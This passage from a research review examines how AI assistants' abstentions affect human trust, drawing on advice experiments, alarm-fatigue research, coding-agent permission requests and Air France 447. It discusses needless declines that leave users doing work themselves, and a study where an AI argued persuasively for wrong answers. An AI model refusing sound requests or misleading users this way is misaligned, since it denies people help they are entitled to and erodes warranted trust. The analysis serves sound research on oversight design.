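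| Acceptance by self-rated experts who had first chosen a poor option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI always advised | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| AI abstained twice | 60.6% | 67.2% |

Both groups started at about the same level of acceptance. Acceptance then fell by 15 points among those who always got advice and rose slightly among those who sometimes got none. The researchers conclude that abstention preserved the experts' acceptance rather than raised it. This is the most natural reading, but it is based on only 182 answers. The gap between the groups afterwards was statistically significant, but neither group's own change was.

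The comparison group also poses a problem, because the AI disagreed with its members on both of the decisions where it gave the abstention group no advice. Over the first six decisions, the comparison group met about three disagreements on average, compared with one in the abstention group. Someone who knows they have picked a good investment may lose patience with an AI that recommends a different one for no clear benefit.

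The researchers checked whether such irritation could explain the result. Among the 55 self-rated experts who always got advice, the number of disagreements with the AI did not predict later acceptance, and acceptance fell further among those who had fewer. But all of them had at least two, so the researchers can't tell from this check how they would have responded to an AI that contradicted them only when they were wrong. Some of the 15-point difference may come from avoiding pointless contradictions. The researchers argue that a real abstaining assistant would also withhold such low-value advice, which is fair if its designers build it to do so.

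The self-rated experts' decisions improved along with their acceptance. On the last two decisions, 87% of their final choices were good if the AI had abstained earlier, compared with 78% if it hadn't. Most of that gap existed before they saw the advice, when 71% and 65% of their choices were good. The advice therefore added 16 points with earlier abstentions and 13 without. Among the remaining participants, 85% of final choices were good with earlier abstentions and 90% without.

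The abstentions also made people's immediate choices worse, as one would expect when an AI withholds sound advice. On decisions three to six, people whose AI sometimes abstained made good final choices 83% of the time, compared with 91% for people who always got advice. The groups did about equally well overall on the last two decisions (86% and 87%), so the abstaining group did not make up for its earlier losses. An assistant that abstained mostly on requests it would have got wrong would do much less immediate harm, or none.

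### Whether saving effort explains the result

Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts accepted more advice because abstentions reduced the work of weighing it, which they call cognitive burden. Experts have a confident opinion to compare with each recommendation, so advice adds to their work. Advice helps people who find the decision itself hard, and an abstention leaves them to make it alone. This might also explain why the radiologists mentioned earlier stopped using an AI's input.

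At the end of the experiment, participants rated statements such as "Understanding the AI was mentally demanding" on a scale from 1 to 5. As the explanation predicts, only self-rated experts reported a lower burden when the AI had abstained. Their average was 2.14, compared with 2.64 when the AI had always advised. The average among the other participants was 2.81 in both cases.

The researchers then estimated how much of the change in acceptance this difference in burden could account for. They combined an estimate of how far abstention had lowered the burden with an estimate of how much more often people with a lower burden accepted advice. For self-rated experts, this gave a gain of 2.3 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2), about 15% of the total difference of 15.1 points.

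The researchers nevertheless write that burden accounts for the effect, partly because their model found almost no direct effect of abstention once burden was included. But the model estimated a single direct effect for all participants. Abstention had almost no overall effect on acceptance because acceptance rose among self-rated experts and fell among the rest, who were three times as numerous. If abstention directly raised acceptance by about 13 points among the experts and lowered it by 5 points among the rest, the average direct effect would also be nearly zero, so most of the experts' gain remains unexplained.

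Another difficulty is that participants reported their burden after they had decided whether to accept the last two recommendations. People who accepted them might have remembered the work as easier because they had not argued with the AI. In that case, acceptance would have lowered reported burden, rather than burden lowering acceptance. The researchers acknowledge that the data are consistent with their explanation but do not prove it. Asking about burden halfway through would have settled the order of events, but they worried that the questions would influence people's later choices.

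One of the statements about burden was "It was difficult to assess when to rely on the AI". Participants who had read that all the advice was high-confidence and high-value might disagree because of those instructions alone. The measure of effort may therefore partly reflect a belief that the AI had vetted its advice. But the self-rated experts did not report greater confidence in the recommendations themselves. Their average confidence in the last two was 76 out of 100 if the AI had abstained earlier and 78 if it hadn't. Experts in both groups also accepted advice at about the same rate before the first abstention, so the instructions alone seem to have had little effect.

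The evidence only slightly supports the prediction that declines make an assistant look weak. Among people who did not see themselves as experts, confidence in the last two recommendations was 65 after abstentions and 69 without them. This fits their lower acceptance, but the overall effect of abstention on confidence was not statistically significant.

The experiment tested only one rate of abstention, two decisions in eight, so it can't show whether self-rated experts would welcome more abstentions or start to find the AI useless. The AI also never gave a wrong answer, so the experiment can't show whether people who accept more right answers also accept more wrong ones. This matters because, as the arithmetic above shows, the value of higher acceptance depends on which answers people would otherwise have rejected. The session lasted about 15 minutes. Over months of use, the relief might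 build up, or people might stop noticing the abstentions.

Abstentions that follow a sensible rule may also affect people differently from random ones. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, describe an AI that gives advice only when it is likely to help the person. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this AI than with systems that gave advice in a fixed way, and they responded more positively to its advice. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of withholding advice, because the advice people received was also better targeted, which could explain why they followed it.

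### Whether the remaining answers look vetted

Research on false news has found that marking some items as unreliable can make people believe the unmarked ones more. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 people in the United States. For some participants, six of the twelve false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Participants rated each headline's accuracy, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The labels lowered the average rating of the labelled headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. They also raised the average rating of the unlabelled false headlines from 0.220 to 0.229, and that of the true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542.

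These changes are tiny, but they were larger in a second study of 1,568 people. The researchers stamped the word "FALSE" in red across three-quarters of the false headlines and asked people which stories they would consider sharing. People would consider sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in a group that saw no stamps.

Pennycook and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable response to ambiguous evidence, because a missing label can mean either that nobody has checked the headline or that somebody has checked it and found it true. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine half of all headlines without error. Out of 100 headlines, fact-checkers label the 25 false ones they examine, which leaves 50 true and 25 false headlines unlabelled. The chance that an unlabelled headline is true is then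 50/75, or 67%, up from 50%.

If the ambiguity causes the effect, removing it should make the effect disappear. For a third group in the second study, the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, so it was clear that nobody had checked the unstamped ones. Willingness to share the unstamped false headlines fell to 26.9%, slightly below the level without any stamps. The share of participants who believed unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

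A similar calculation applies to an assistant that abstains. In the example of 100 requests, abstaining raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 92%, so people who trust the remaining answers more are correct to do so on average. The danger is that they also trust the six remaining wrong answers more, along with the 69 right ones.

Inferring that an assistant checks its answers carefully because it often abstains is a mistake if its abstentions have little to do with its errors. This seemed to be the case for Claude Sonnet 5 in the Arctic test, so someone who made that inference would have trusted its answers far too much.

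The effect could be stronger for an assistant than for headlines, because people may assume that software checks each answer before giving it, whereas readers know that fact-checkers can't examine everything. But it could also be weaker or even reversed, because an assistant is both the author and the checker. A label on a false story casts doubt on whoever published it and makes the fact-checker look competent. When an assistant declines to answer, that is evidence of both careful checking and limited ability, and the two impressions might cancel out.

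Direct tests have not found the effect so far. The self-rated experts in the financial experiment were no more confident in the AI's advice after it had abstained, even though the instructions encouraged them to be. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, abstentions didn't change how accurate people thought the remaining answers were. Both results count against a large effect, but neither study was big enough to rule out a small one like that in the first headline study, where ratings rose by about one point on a 100-point scale.

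### Learning from results

People wouldn't need to guess what a decline implies about the other answers if they could learn from experience how often those answers are right. They can learn this quite well when they find out straight away whether each answer was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots move across a screen for one second. They then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, along with a confidence score, and said whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue. After each of the 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged the AI correctly.

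The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores meant different things.

| The AI's confidence scores | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low confidence meant it was probably right | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted within a few minutes to an AI whose confidence scores were too high or too low, but they had much more trouble when the scores were reversed. In the group that saw reversed scores, 44% of participants were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

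Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If the AI states a confidence *c*, the person estimates its chance of being right, *v*, as follows:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. Once they know the result, they compare it with their estimate. Baseline trust changes by a learning rate multiplied by (*g* − *v*), where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The value of *w* changes in a similar way.

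At the start, the average participant had a *b* of about 0.60 and a *w* of about 0.69. They therefore thought answers with a stated confidence of 50% were right about 65% of the time, and answers with a stated confidence of 90% were right about 89% of the time. Suppose an answer with a stated confidence of 90% turns out to be wrong. In the group with the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust after an error was 0.46, so *b* falls by 0.46 × 0.89, or about 0.41, to 0.19. The participant then thinks an answer with a stated confidence of 50% has a 55% chance of being right. People in that group adjusted their baseline trust faster after an error than after a correct answer, while the reverse was true with the underconfident AI.

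The AI in this experiment never abstained, but the model suggests that people would find it hard to learn whether an assistant abstains too often, because a declined request gives them no result to compare with an estimate. In the example of 100 requests, an overseer could learn over time that 92% of the answers are right, and so might come to trust them about the right amount. But they couldn't learn that 11 of the 25 declines were needless, even if they later found the correct answers to all 25 requests, because they would never see what the assistant would have answered.

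Many people who use an AI at work don't get immediate feedback on its answers either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without that feedback. In the third of its four experiments, about 200 students each discussed five reasoning questions with an AI. For each student, the AI argued either for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure about. About half of the students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

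| Share of students who adopted the AI's wrong answer on the fifth question | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students were much less likely to follow an AI that had misled them before. Without feedback, 48% followed the AI that had always been wrong and 38% followed the one that had always been right, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment without feedback ended with a question that students felt unsure about. On that question, 90% followed the AI that had always been right and 89% followed the one that had always been wrong.

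Students noticed some signs of trouble on their own. In that earlier experiment, they followed both AIs about equally on the last question, but in a survey afterwards they rated the consistently wrong one as incorrect more often (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale). In another experiment, students who received feedback still adopted the consistently wrong AI's answer on 61% of the final questions, even though they afterwards rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. A survey that asks users whether they find an assistant reliable could therefore miss many cases in which they accept its wrong answers.

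An assistant that abstains well might raise the accuracy of its answers from 80% to 92%, but these results suggest that people without feedback may not notice. Any change in how often they accept answers would then have to come from the declines and what people take them to mean. None of the four experiments included an AI that declined, so they can't show whether an honest "I don't know" could partly make up for the missing feedback. The AI was also told to argue as persuasively as possible for its assigned answer, and the students had no financial incentive to answer correctly, so people might be harder to sway in ordinary use.

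Jones and colleagues also found that people start out trusting an AI and mostly lower their trust from there. In their fourth experiment, where participants got feedback, people adopted the AI's answer in 83% of first-question disagreements. The rate was 90% after four correct answers, which was not a statistically significant rise, and 55% after a mixed record. When users already largely trust an assistant, it gains little by appearing careful and more by avoiding visible mistakes. This fits the finding that abstention prevented a fall in acceptance among self-rated experts without clearly raising it.

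The two studies had different results when people kept receiving advice without feedback. In the financial experiment, self-rated experts accepted less and less advice, although all of it was sound. In the other study, the students who got no feedback showed no general decline in acceptance over their conversations. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability didn't make the students harder to persuade either, whereas self-rated expertise in finance made a large difference in the financial experiment.

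The form of the advice may explain some of this. The students could question the AI, while the financial advice was fixed text. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations changed students' answers 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a one-line recommendation without reasons. People may tire sooner of advice they can't question. If so, abstaining would do more to maintain acceptance in a tool that issues written recommendations than in one that people talk to.

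## Judging how many declines are too many: evidence from alarms

No experiment described so far has made an assistant decline more and more often until people gave up on it. The closest thing we have to evidence of where the limit might be comes from decades of research on alarms that go off too often in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms. How well those results apply to assistants depends on how closely a decline resembles an alarm.

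An assistant that abstains has a kind of alarm, a detector that estimates whether the assistant's draft answer is wrong. If the detector goes off, the assistant declines to answer.

| | The draft is wrong | The draft is right |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant declines | Justified decline (true alarm) | Needless decline (false alarm) |
| The assistant answers | Confident wrong answer (miss) | Right answer (silence, and all is well) |

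In alarm research, the positive predictive value is the share of alarms that signal a real problem. The equivalent for an assistant is the precision of its declines, or the share of declines that were warranted.

Declines differ from alarms in some important ways. A nurse who finds nothing wrong can silence an alarm and go back to work within seconds, but after a decline the user has to do the whole task, which takes just as long whether or not the decline was needless. The nurse also finds out that the alarm was false, whereas the user never sees the draft the assistant withheld. And people can ignore an alarm and carry on as before, but someone who ignores a decline still has no answer and has to guess, reword the request or try another tool.

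### Why rare errors make most declines needless

Suppose an assistant would get 10% of requests wrong if it answered them all. Its detector catches 80% of the wrong drafts, but also stops 20% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 requests, this gives:

| | Draft wrong | Draft right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Answered | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| All requests | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

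The assistant declines 260 of 1,000 requests (26%), and only 80 of those declines (31%) prevent an error. The detector classifies 80% of both correct and incorrect drafts accurately, but correct drafts are nine times as common, so most of the drafts it stops are correct. The declines reduce the error rate on answered requests from 10% to 2.7% (20 of 740).

An assistant that answered every request would get 900 right. This one gets 720 right and declines 260, so an overseer who accepts all its answers must handle at least 180 of the declined requests correctly to do as well. That is 69%, the same as the share of declines that were needless. If the overseer handles only 60% of them correctly, the total is 876, and the team makes more mistakes than if the assistant had never declined.

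If the assistant improves and the detector stays the same, the precision of declines gets worse.

| Error rate if it answered everything | Requests declined | Precision of declines | Error rate on answered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 26% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 23% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 21% | 4% | 0.3% |

In the last row, the assistant still declines about a fifth of all requests, and 24 of every 25 declines are needless. To reach a precision of 50% while catching 80% of errors, the detector would have to stop no more than about 0.8% of correct drafts. A real detector might do worse than the table suggests, because the few errors a very good assistant still makes may be the hardest to spot.

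Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that even alarms with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings, because the danger is rare. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) give the same explanation in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*.

The rarity of errors also makes test results misleading. Developers often test a detector on hard questions, half of which the assistant may get wrong. On such a set, the detector in the example would have a precision of 80%, but in use, with a 10% error rate, its precision would be 31%. Anyone judging an assistant needs to know how precise its declines are on its own users' requests.

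### The cry-wolf effect

People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly to later alarms or stop responding. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote about it in the 1980s.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, meaning that they matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. For example, they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none.

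Matching usually produces more errors than a fixed rule, even though it seems reasonable. The table shows how often each approach leads to the right decision, assuming that people can't tell which alarms are true and that both kinds of error are equally bad.

| Share of alarms that are true | Response rate under matching | Right decisions under matching | Right decisions under the best fixed rule |
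|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% (ignore every alarm) |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% (either rule) |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 75% (respond to every alarm) |

In the first row, someone who matches their response rate to the share of alarms that are true also ignores three-quarters of the true alarms. If a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted trip, they should respond to every alarm, even when only 25% are true.

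According to Manzey and colleagues, the participants tested by Getty and colleagues mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, and were clearly slower when only 25% were. Response speed seems to have changed at a certain level of reliability, whereas matching implies a gradual decline.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people, who did a quality-control task with an alarm alongside other work. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. When participants couldn't check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most participants ignored many of them. In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against the underlying data, though this left less time for their other task. This made the cry-wolf effect, people's tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones, much smaller. The reduction held even when checking took more effort, although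 the amount of other work also made a difference.

Users usually can't check whether a decline was needless, so the experiments in which participants couldn't check the alarms match their situation more closely. An assistant could let users see the withheld draft on request, but the draft might mislead them. In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, the AI's prediction on a declined picture often misled the people who saw it.

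### False alarms and trust in silence

Several experiments suggest that false alarms do more than make people slower to respond to alarms. In Joachim Meyer's terms, they reduce reliance as well as compliance. Needless declines might therefore also make people rely less on an assistant's answers.

In Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. A quarter of the students had no help. The others had an aid that gave spoken alerts. The aid was either perfect or wrong in 40% of trials, and each imperfect aid made only one kind of error, false alarms or misses.

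| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in 80 trials | 0 | 40 | 72 | 8 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Tracking error before any alert or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

(The text of the study gives the first two tracking figures the other way round. It also describes tracking as somewhat better with the perfect aid, so the two numbers appear to be transposed, and the table swaps them.)

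Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well someone tells failures from normal readings, and a score of zero means guessing. For a person who makes both kinds of error equally often, a d′ of 3.03 corresponds to being right about 94% of the time, 2.61 to about 90% and 2.04 to about 85%. The students whose aid was prone to false alarms did significantly worse than those with no aid, but the students whose aid missed failures did not.

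The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But they tracked the target much worse than students with the perfect aid. This suggests that the false alarms had made them distrust the aid's silence, so they kept looking at the gauge.

Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. People notice false alarms more easily than misses, and may conclude that the aid is generally bad. The number of alerts may also have distracted the students, since one group heard 72 and another only eight. The experiment can't separate the effect of too many alerts from the effect of too many false ones. It also had only about eight students in each group.

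A later experiment removed much of this difficulty. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images. A red or green cue came before every image, so a less accurate system didn't interrupt people more often, and students learned after each image whether they had been right. In two of the groups, the green "no threat" cues were right 90% of the time, but the red cues were right 95% of the time in one group and only 75% in the other. Students used the green cues in the first group but showed no sign of using them in the second. Making the green cues less accurate, however, had no clear effect on how students responded to red ones.

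If the same holds for AI assistants, needless declines would make people doubt an assistant's answers, even if the answers are as accurate as before. This is the opposite of the worry that declines make the remaining answers look vetted. But students in both experiments learned the right response after every trial, whereas users of an assistant rarely learn that a decline was needless. Any such effect should therefore be weaker for them. Nahar and colleagues found no sign of one.

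False alarms also do more harm when people are busy. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch for system failures. When the pilots had little else to do, they caught every failure in all conditions. When they were busy inspecting a target, they caught 92% of failures without an aid, 58% with an aid prone to misses and 42% with one prone to false alarms. After an alert from the false-alarm-prone aid, they took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with 4.5 seconds for a perfect aid. The false-alarm-prone aid gave only three false alarms in the whole experiment, so it may take only a few for people to start delaying their response.

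An exception is *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), which tested student pilots with a display that warned of aircraft on a collision course. The system gave as many false alerts as misses in one experiment and four false alerts for every miss in another. The pilots complied less with the system that gave more false alerts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at a task similar to flying. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that misses were the more harmful error and that designers could justify some extra false alerts. The best balance evidently depends on the task, even among experiments from the same research group.

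### Reminders and alarms in hospitals

Laboratory experiments on alarms last about an hour, but doctors and nurses work with alarms for years. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians' software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

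Clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative drop in the acceptance rate, so a clinician who accepts 20% at three reminders per visit would be expected to accept about 14% at four and 10% at five. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and each increase of five percentage points in that share was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference to acceptance.

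These comparisons are between clinicians, and those who got the most reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more of their reminders, which fits badly with a simple rule that more alerts lead to less acceptance. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a factor they hadn't measured explains this result, such as having patients who take many medicines. They also cite a well-known review that found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override.

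Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who first accepted it. Many repeats concerned decisions clinicians had already made, and they may often have been right to override them. The study did not assess which overrides were mistakes. At a hospital where staff removed irrelevant drug alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. This was in the expected direction, but pharmacists still overrode most alerts.

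It's less clear that people tire of an alert simply because time passes. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder. They suspect that patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But in an earlier experiment they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

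Hospital staff call the wider problem alarm fatigue, meaning slower or fewer responses to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. Much has been written about it, but little of that work measures behaviour. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that questionnaires were the most common way to measure it. Only two of the studies took place in a laboratory, and the review did not assess the studies' quality. Its proposed definition covers alarms that are frequent or that require no action, so it doesn't show whether a limit on AI declines should apply to their total number or to the share that are needless.

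One questionnaire study breaks down its results by the share of useless alarms. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, Ali and Alharbi (2024) surveyed 216 nurses at two hospitals in Makkah and scored their fatigue on a scale from 0 to 52.

| Share of alarms that needed no action, as nurses reported it | Average fatigue score |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | 27.6 |
| 30–50% | 31.2 |
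| Above 70% | 35.4 |

Fatigue scores rise steadily with the share of alarms that are pointless, but the nurses reported both. Nurses who are fed up with alarms may well remember more of them as pointless.

Low fatigue can also be a bad sign. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said the alerts in their records system were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Similarly, a survey could find little fatigue among people who have stopped using an assistant for anything important. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reports that staff in some hospitals have gone further and switched alarms off. Of its 48 studies on alerts, 30 reported mainly harmful effects, such as extra work and interruptions.

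### Air traffic controllers who did not stop listening

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from people doing their real jobs. Air traffic controllers get an alert when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, used radar records to reconstruct what controllers did around 495 such alerts. About 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

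Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that got no response, but there was no evidence that controllers there had ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. An overlapping analysis of five facilities by the same group, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close together. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

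This is probably largely because controllers watch the aircraft all the time, so the alert backs up a judgement they have often already made, and they can check it at a glance. This fits the finding that being able to check an alarm greatly reduces the cry-wolf effect. An overseer who follows each case closely and uses the assistant as a second opinion might tolerate frequent declines just as well, but someone who hands over a request and waits for the result might not.

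The share of true alerts was also fairly high, between 42% and 72%. In the experiment on response times, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alerts were true, so these controllers may not have had enough false alerts to slow them down. Alerts in other air traffic systems have been less reliable. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged that 313 of 315 conflict alerts at a West African centre over 11 months were false, partly because the system combined position data badly. The study of 495 alerts can't show how controllers behave when so many alerts are false or a nuisance.

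### Permission requests from coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run software on a person's computer, are a current example of AI that often interrupts its users. Until recently, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asked for approval by default before writing any file or running any command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). A permission request is closer to an alarm that is almost always false than to a decline, because the agent has already worked out what to do and needs only a click.

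Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people were checking, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

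The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with real projects. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been tired, or may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to stress how badly people do. Even so, with a detection rate of 5%, the approval step offered very little protection by that stage.

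Many users also avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with them bypassed. People pay more attention when the agent presents a plan for approval, and they reject 39% of plans. Plans give people more to disagree about, so the difference isn't only due to how often the agent asks.

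This applies most directly to assistants that decline but offer an "answer anyway" button, which makes a decline much like a permission request. If most declines are unnecessary, people will usually get a right answer when they press the button, and may soon press it without thinking. In the earlier example with a precision of 31%, someone who always pressed it would be back to an error rate of 10%. They would get no benefit from abstention and would have to make an extra click on a quarter of their requests.

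### Counting declines per hour

Engineers who design alarms for refineries and power stations consider the number of alarms as well as the share that are false. Two of their main references, the guide EEMUA 191 and the standard ISA-18.2, assess an alarm system partly by how many alarms each operator receives in a given period. An operator has limited time to deal with alarms, even if all of them are true.

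The same abstention rate can mean very different amounts of work. At 26%, a lawyer who asks an assistant ten questions a day gets two or three declines, which is hardly a burden. A claims handler who processes 50 requests an hour gets 13. If each takes five minutes to settle by hand, that is 65 minutes of work every hour. A backlog would build up even if every decline were justified and the claims handler trusted the assistant completely.

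If the claims handler can spare 30 minutes an hour, they can settle six declined claims, so the assistant can abstain on at most 12% of requests. The limits for alarms would not help here because they assume that an operator only has to respond to a signal, while the claims handler has to finish a whole task that the assistant left undone. Declines may come in bursts, for example when a new type of claim appears, so an hourly average can hide the worst periods.

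### Which lessons carry over to declines

The arithmetic of rare errors holds for any imperfect detector, so it applies directly to assistants. A developer can get real numbers for this calculation by keeping the drafts the assistant withheld and having someone check a sample. The limit on a person's time also applies directly.

People will probably also look for ways around declines that rarely help them, as clinicians, nurses and programmers do with alerts and requests. But no figure from those settings can serve as a limit. In one set of experiments, the cry-wolf effect appeared when half or fewer of the alarms were true. In another, it appeared only when somewhere below 39% were true, and it didn't appear among air traffic controllers at all.

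It is still unclear whether needless declines reduce trust in an assistant's answers. They did not do so overall in the financial experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, but each participant saw only two. People might react more like the students did to false alarms if they could tell that a decline was needless, for instance because they already knew the answer or immediately got it from another assistant.

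The finding that false alarms do more harm than misses is the least likely to carry over to AI assistants. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose aid missed a failure still caught it 95% of the time, because they could see the gauge and knew they couldn't rely much on the aid's silence. An assistant's miss is a wrong answer, often with plausible reasons attached, and the reader may have nothing to check it against. Experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues showed that people often accept such answers. A designer who cut needless declines based on the alarm research alone could let through more of the errors that people are worst at catching.

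## Showing that a system is only partly working: evidence from aviation and process control

Research on alarms treats each signal as an interruption, but an assistant that declines one request still answers others, so it resembles a machine in a degraded mode, which keeps working with some functions lost. Pilots and power station operators have dealt with degraded modes for decades, and investigators have studied what happened when people misunderstood them.

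The display of a partly working system should show users which functions have stopped and which still work properly. Users also need to know whether the absence of a signal means that all is well or that the system could not make an assessment. In the German screening study, radiologists could not tell which of these a missing tag meant.

Degraded modes in aircraft are only partly comparable to an assistant's abstentions, because they are rare and sudden and affect everything the crew does until they end, while abstentions are routine and usually concern a single request. Cockpits and control rooms therefore provide a good deal of evidence on what people need to see when an assistant declines, but little on how often it should decline.

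### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later, and France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight second by second. Its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) is one of the most detailed accounts of people losing track of what a partly working system was doing.

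The A330 takes three separate measurements of its airspeed from probes in the airflow. Its flight control computers normally use the middle value. If one value differs too much from the other two, they discard it and average the rest. If those two also differ too much, the computers reject them and switch to a control mode with fewer protections. They also switch if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This is much like abstention, because the computers stop using a value that is probably wrong.

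Shortly after 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and the controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". Under normal law, the computers limit the angle at which the wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, so the aircraft can't stall even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. (In a stall, this angle is so steep that the wings lose much of their lift.) Under alternate law, the pilots get a stall warning but no longer have that protection.

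The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were flying. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent but displayed no message about this. The pilots saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and a notice that protections were lost. That notice was too broad, because one protection still worked. Another message showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the pilots to think the main danger was flying too fast.

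Within about ten seconds, one pilot said "we've lost the speeds", but neither pilot called for the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed. The other pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed until it stalled. The left-hand display had shown the wrong speed for only 29 seconds.

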